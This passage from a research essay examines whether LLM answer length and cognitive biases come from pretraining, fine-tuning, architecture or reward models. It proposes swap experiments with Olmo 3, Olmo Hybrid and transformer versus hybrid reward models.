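The five sequences can't show how much of a habit comes from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) addressed this by taking two pretrained models, each with its own fine-tuning dataset, and also training each one on the other's dataset. They tested the four resulting combinations for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, so pretraining was the main source of these biases.

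Length may be different. The SFT experiments by Zhao and colleagues weren't designed as a swap, but they contain a similar grid, in which both the base model and the training examples affected answer length, the examples somewhat more. Switching from Alpaca's highest-rated examples to its longest roughly doubled the length of answers from both 7-billion-parameter models. Switching the base model from Mistral to Llama 2 multiplied length by 1.5 with the highest-rated examples and by 1.9 with the longest, though differences in training settings and the token limit may explain part of this.

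A full swap experiment on length would use the same settings throughout and repeat each combination with different random seeds. Ideally, one base model would predate chatbots and the other would come after them, since newer pretraining data contains chatbot text. Olmo 3's base model would count as the newer kind because its developers added instructions and written-out reasoning late in pretraining.

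### Swapping the architecture

None of these designs tests the effect of architecture. Testing it would require training two architectures on the same pretraining data, giving them the same post-training, and measuring response length after each stage. A search found no study that has done this, but a nearly matched pair of models exists.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, built a 7-billion-parameter model to compare with Olmo 3. In a transformer, attention layers let each token draw directly on earlier ones. Olmo Hybrid replaces three-quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. The two models have almost the same number of parameters and very similar pretraining. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on a general-knowledge test with 49% fewer training tokens. Merrill and colleagues also applied Olmo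 3's post-training recipe to the hybrid.

A first comparison of length might need no new training. Qiu and colleagues note that the hybrid's only released checkpoint of this kind is from after DPO. They sampled answers from it and from Olmo 3's DPO checkpoint, using the same pool of 300 requests and the same sampling settings, so someone could compare the average lengths of those answers.

If the lengths differed, factors other than architecture could explain it. The two models had slightly different data late in pretraining, and their developers extended them to long texts by different methods. The hybrid is also more accurate on most benchmarks, and a model that more often assigns high probability to its answer may write less. Researchers could reduce the effect of accuracy by comparing base checkpoints with equal accuracy instead of equal training.

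A bigger obstacle to using this pair to study simplicity bias is that the two models might be equally biased towards simplicity. Merrill and colleagues show that the hybrid can carry out some computations that neither a transformer nor a purely recurrent network can, but they don't show which functions it favours. A better test would compare architectures whose biases are known to differ. Teney and colleagues found that changing the activation function in an untrained GPT-2 from ReLU to tanh made its output more complex, so researchers could pretrain two models that differ only in their activation function.

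In Olmo 3's recipe, the preference for longer answers is already in the comparisons, which came from other models, so a hybrid trained on them would learn from the same bias as a transformer. If simplicity bias causes verbosity by making reward models rely on length, researchers would need to vary the reward model's architecture. They could train a transformer and a hybrid as reward models on the same comparisons, then measure how closely each one's scores correlate with length among answers to the same request. Both base models are public, so this would need no new pretraining.

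The full experiment would use each reward model to train both a transformer and a hybrid, making four combinations. If answer length depended mainly on the reward model, that would suggest the bias enters through the reward. If it depended mainly on the model being trained, the cause would have to be how that architecture learns to write and stop. Each combination would need several runs, because the differences could be small compared with the variation between runs.
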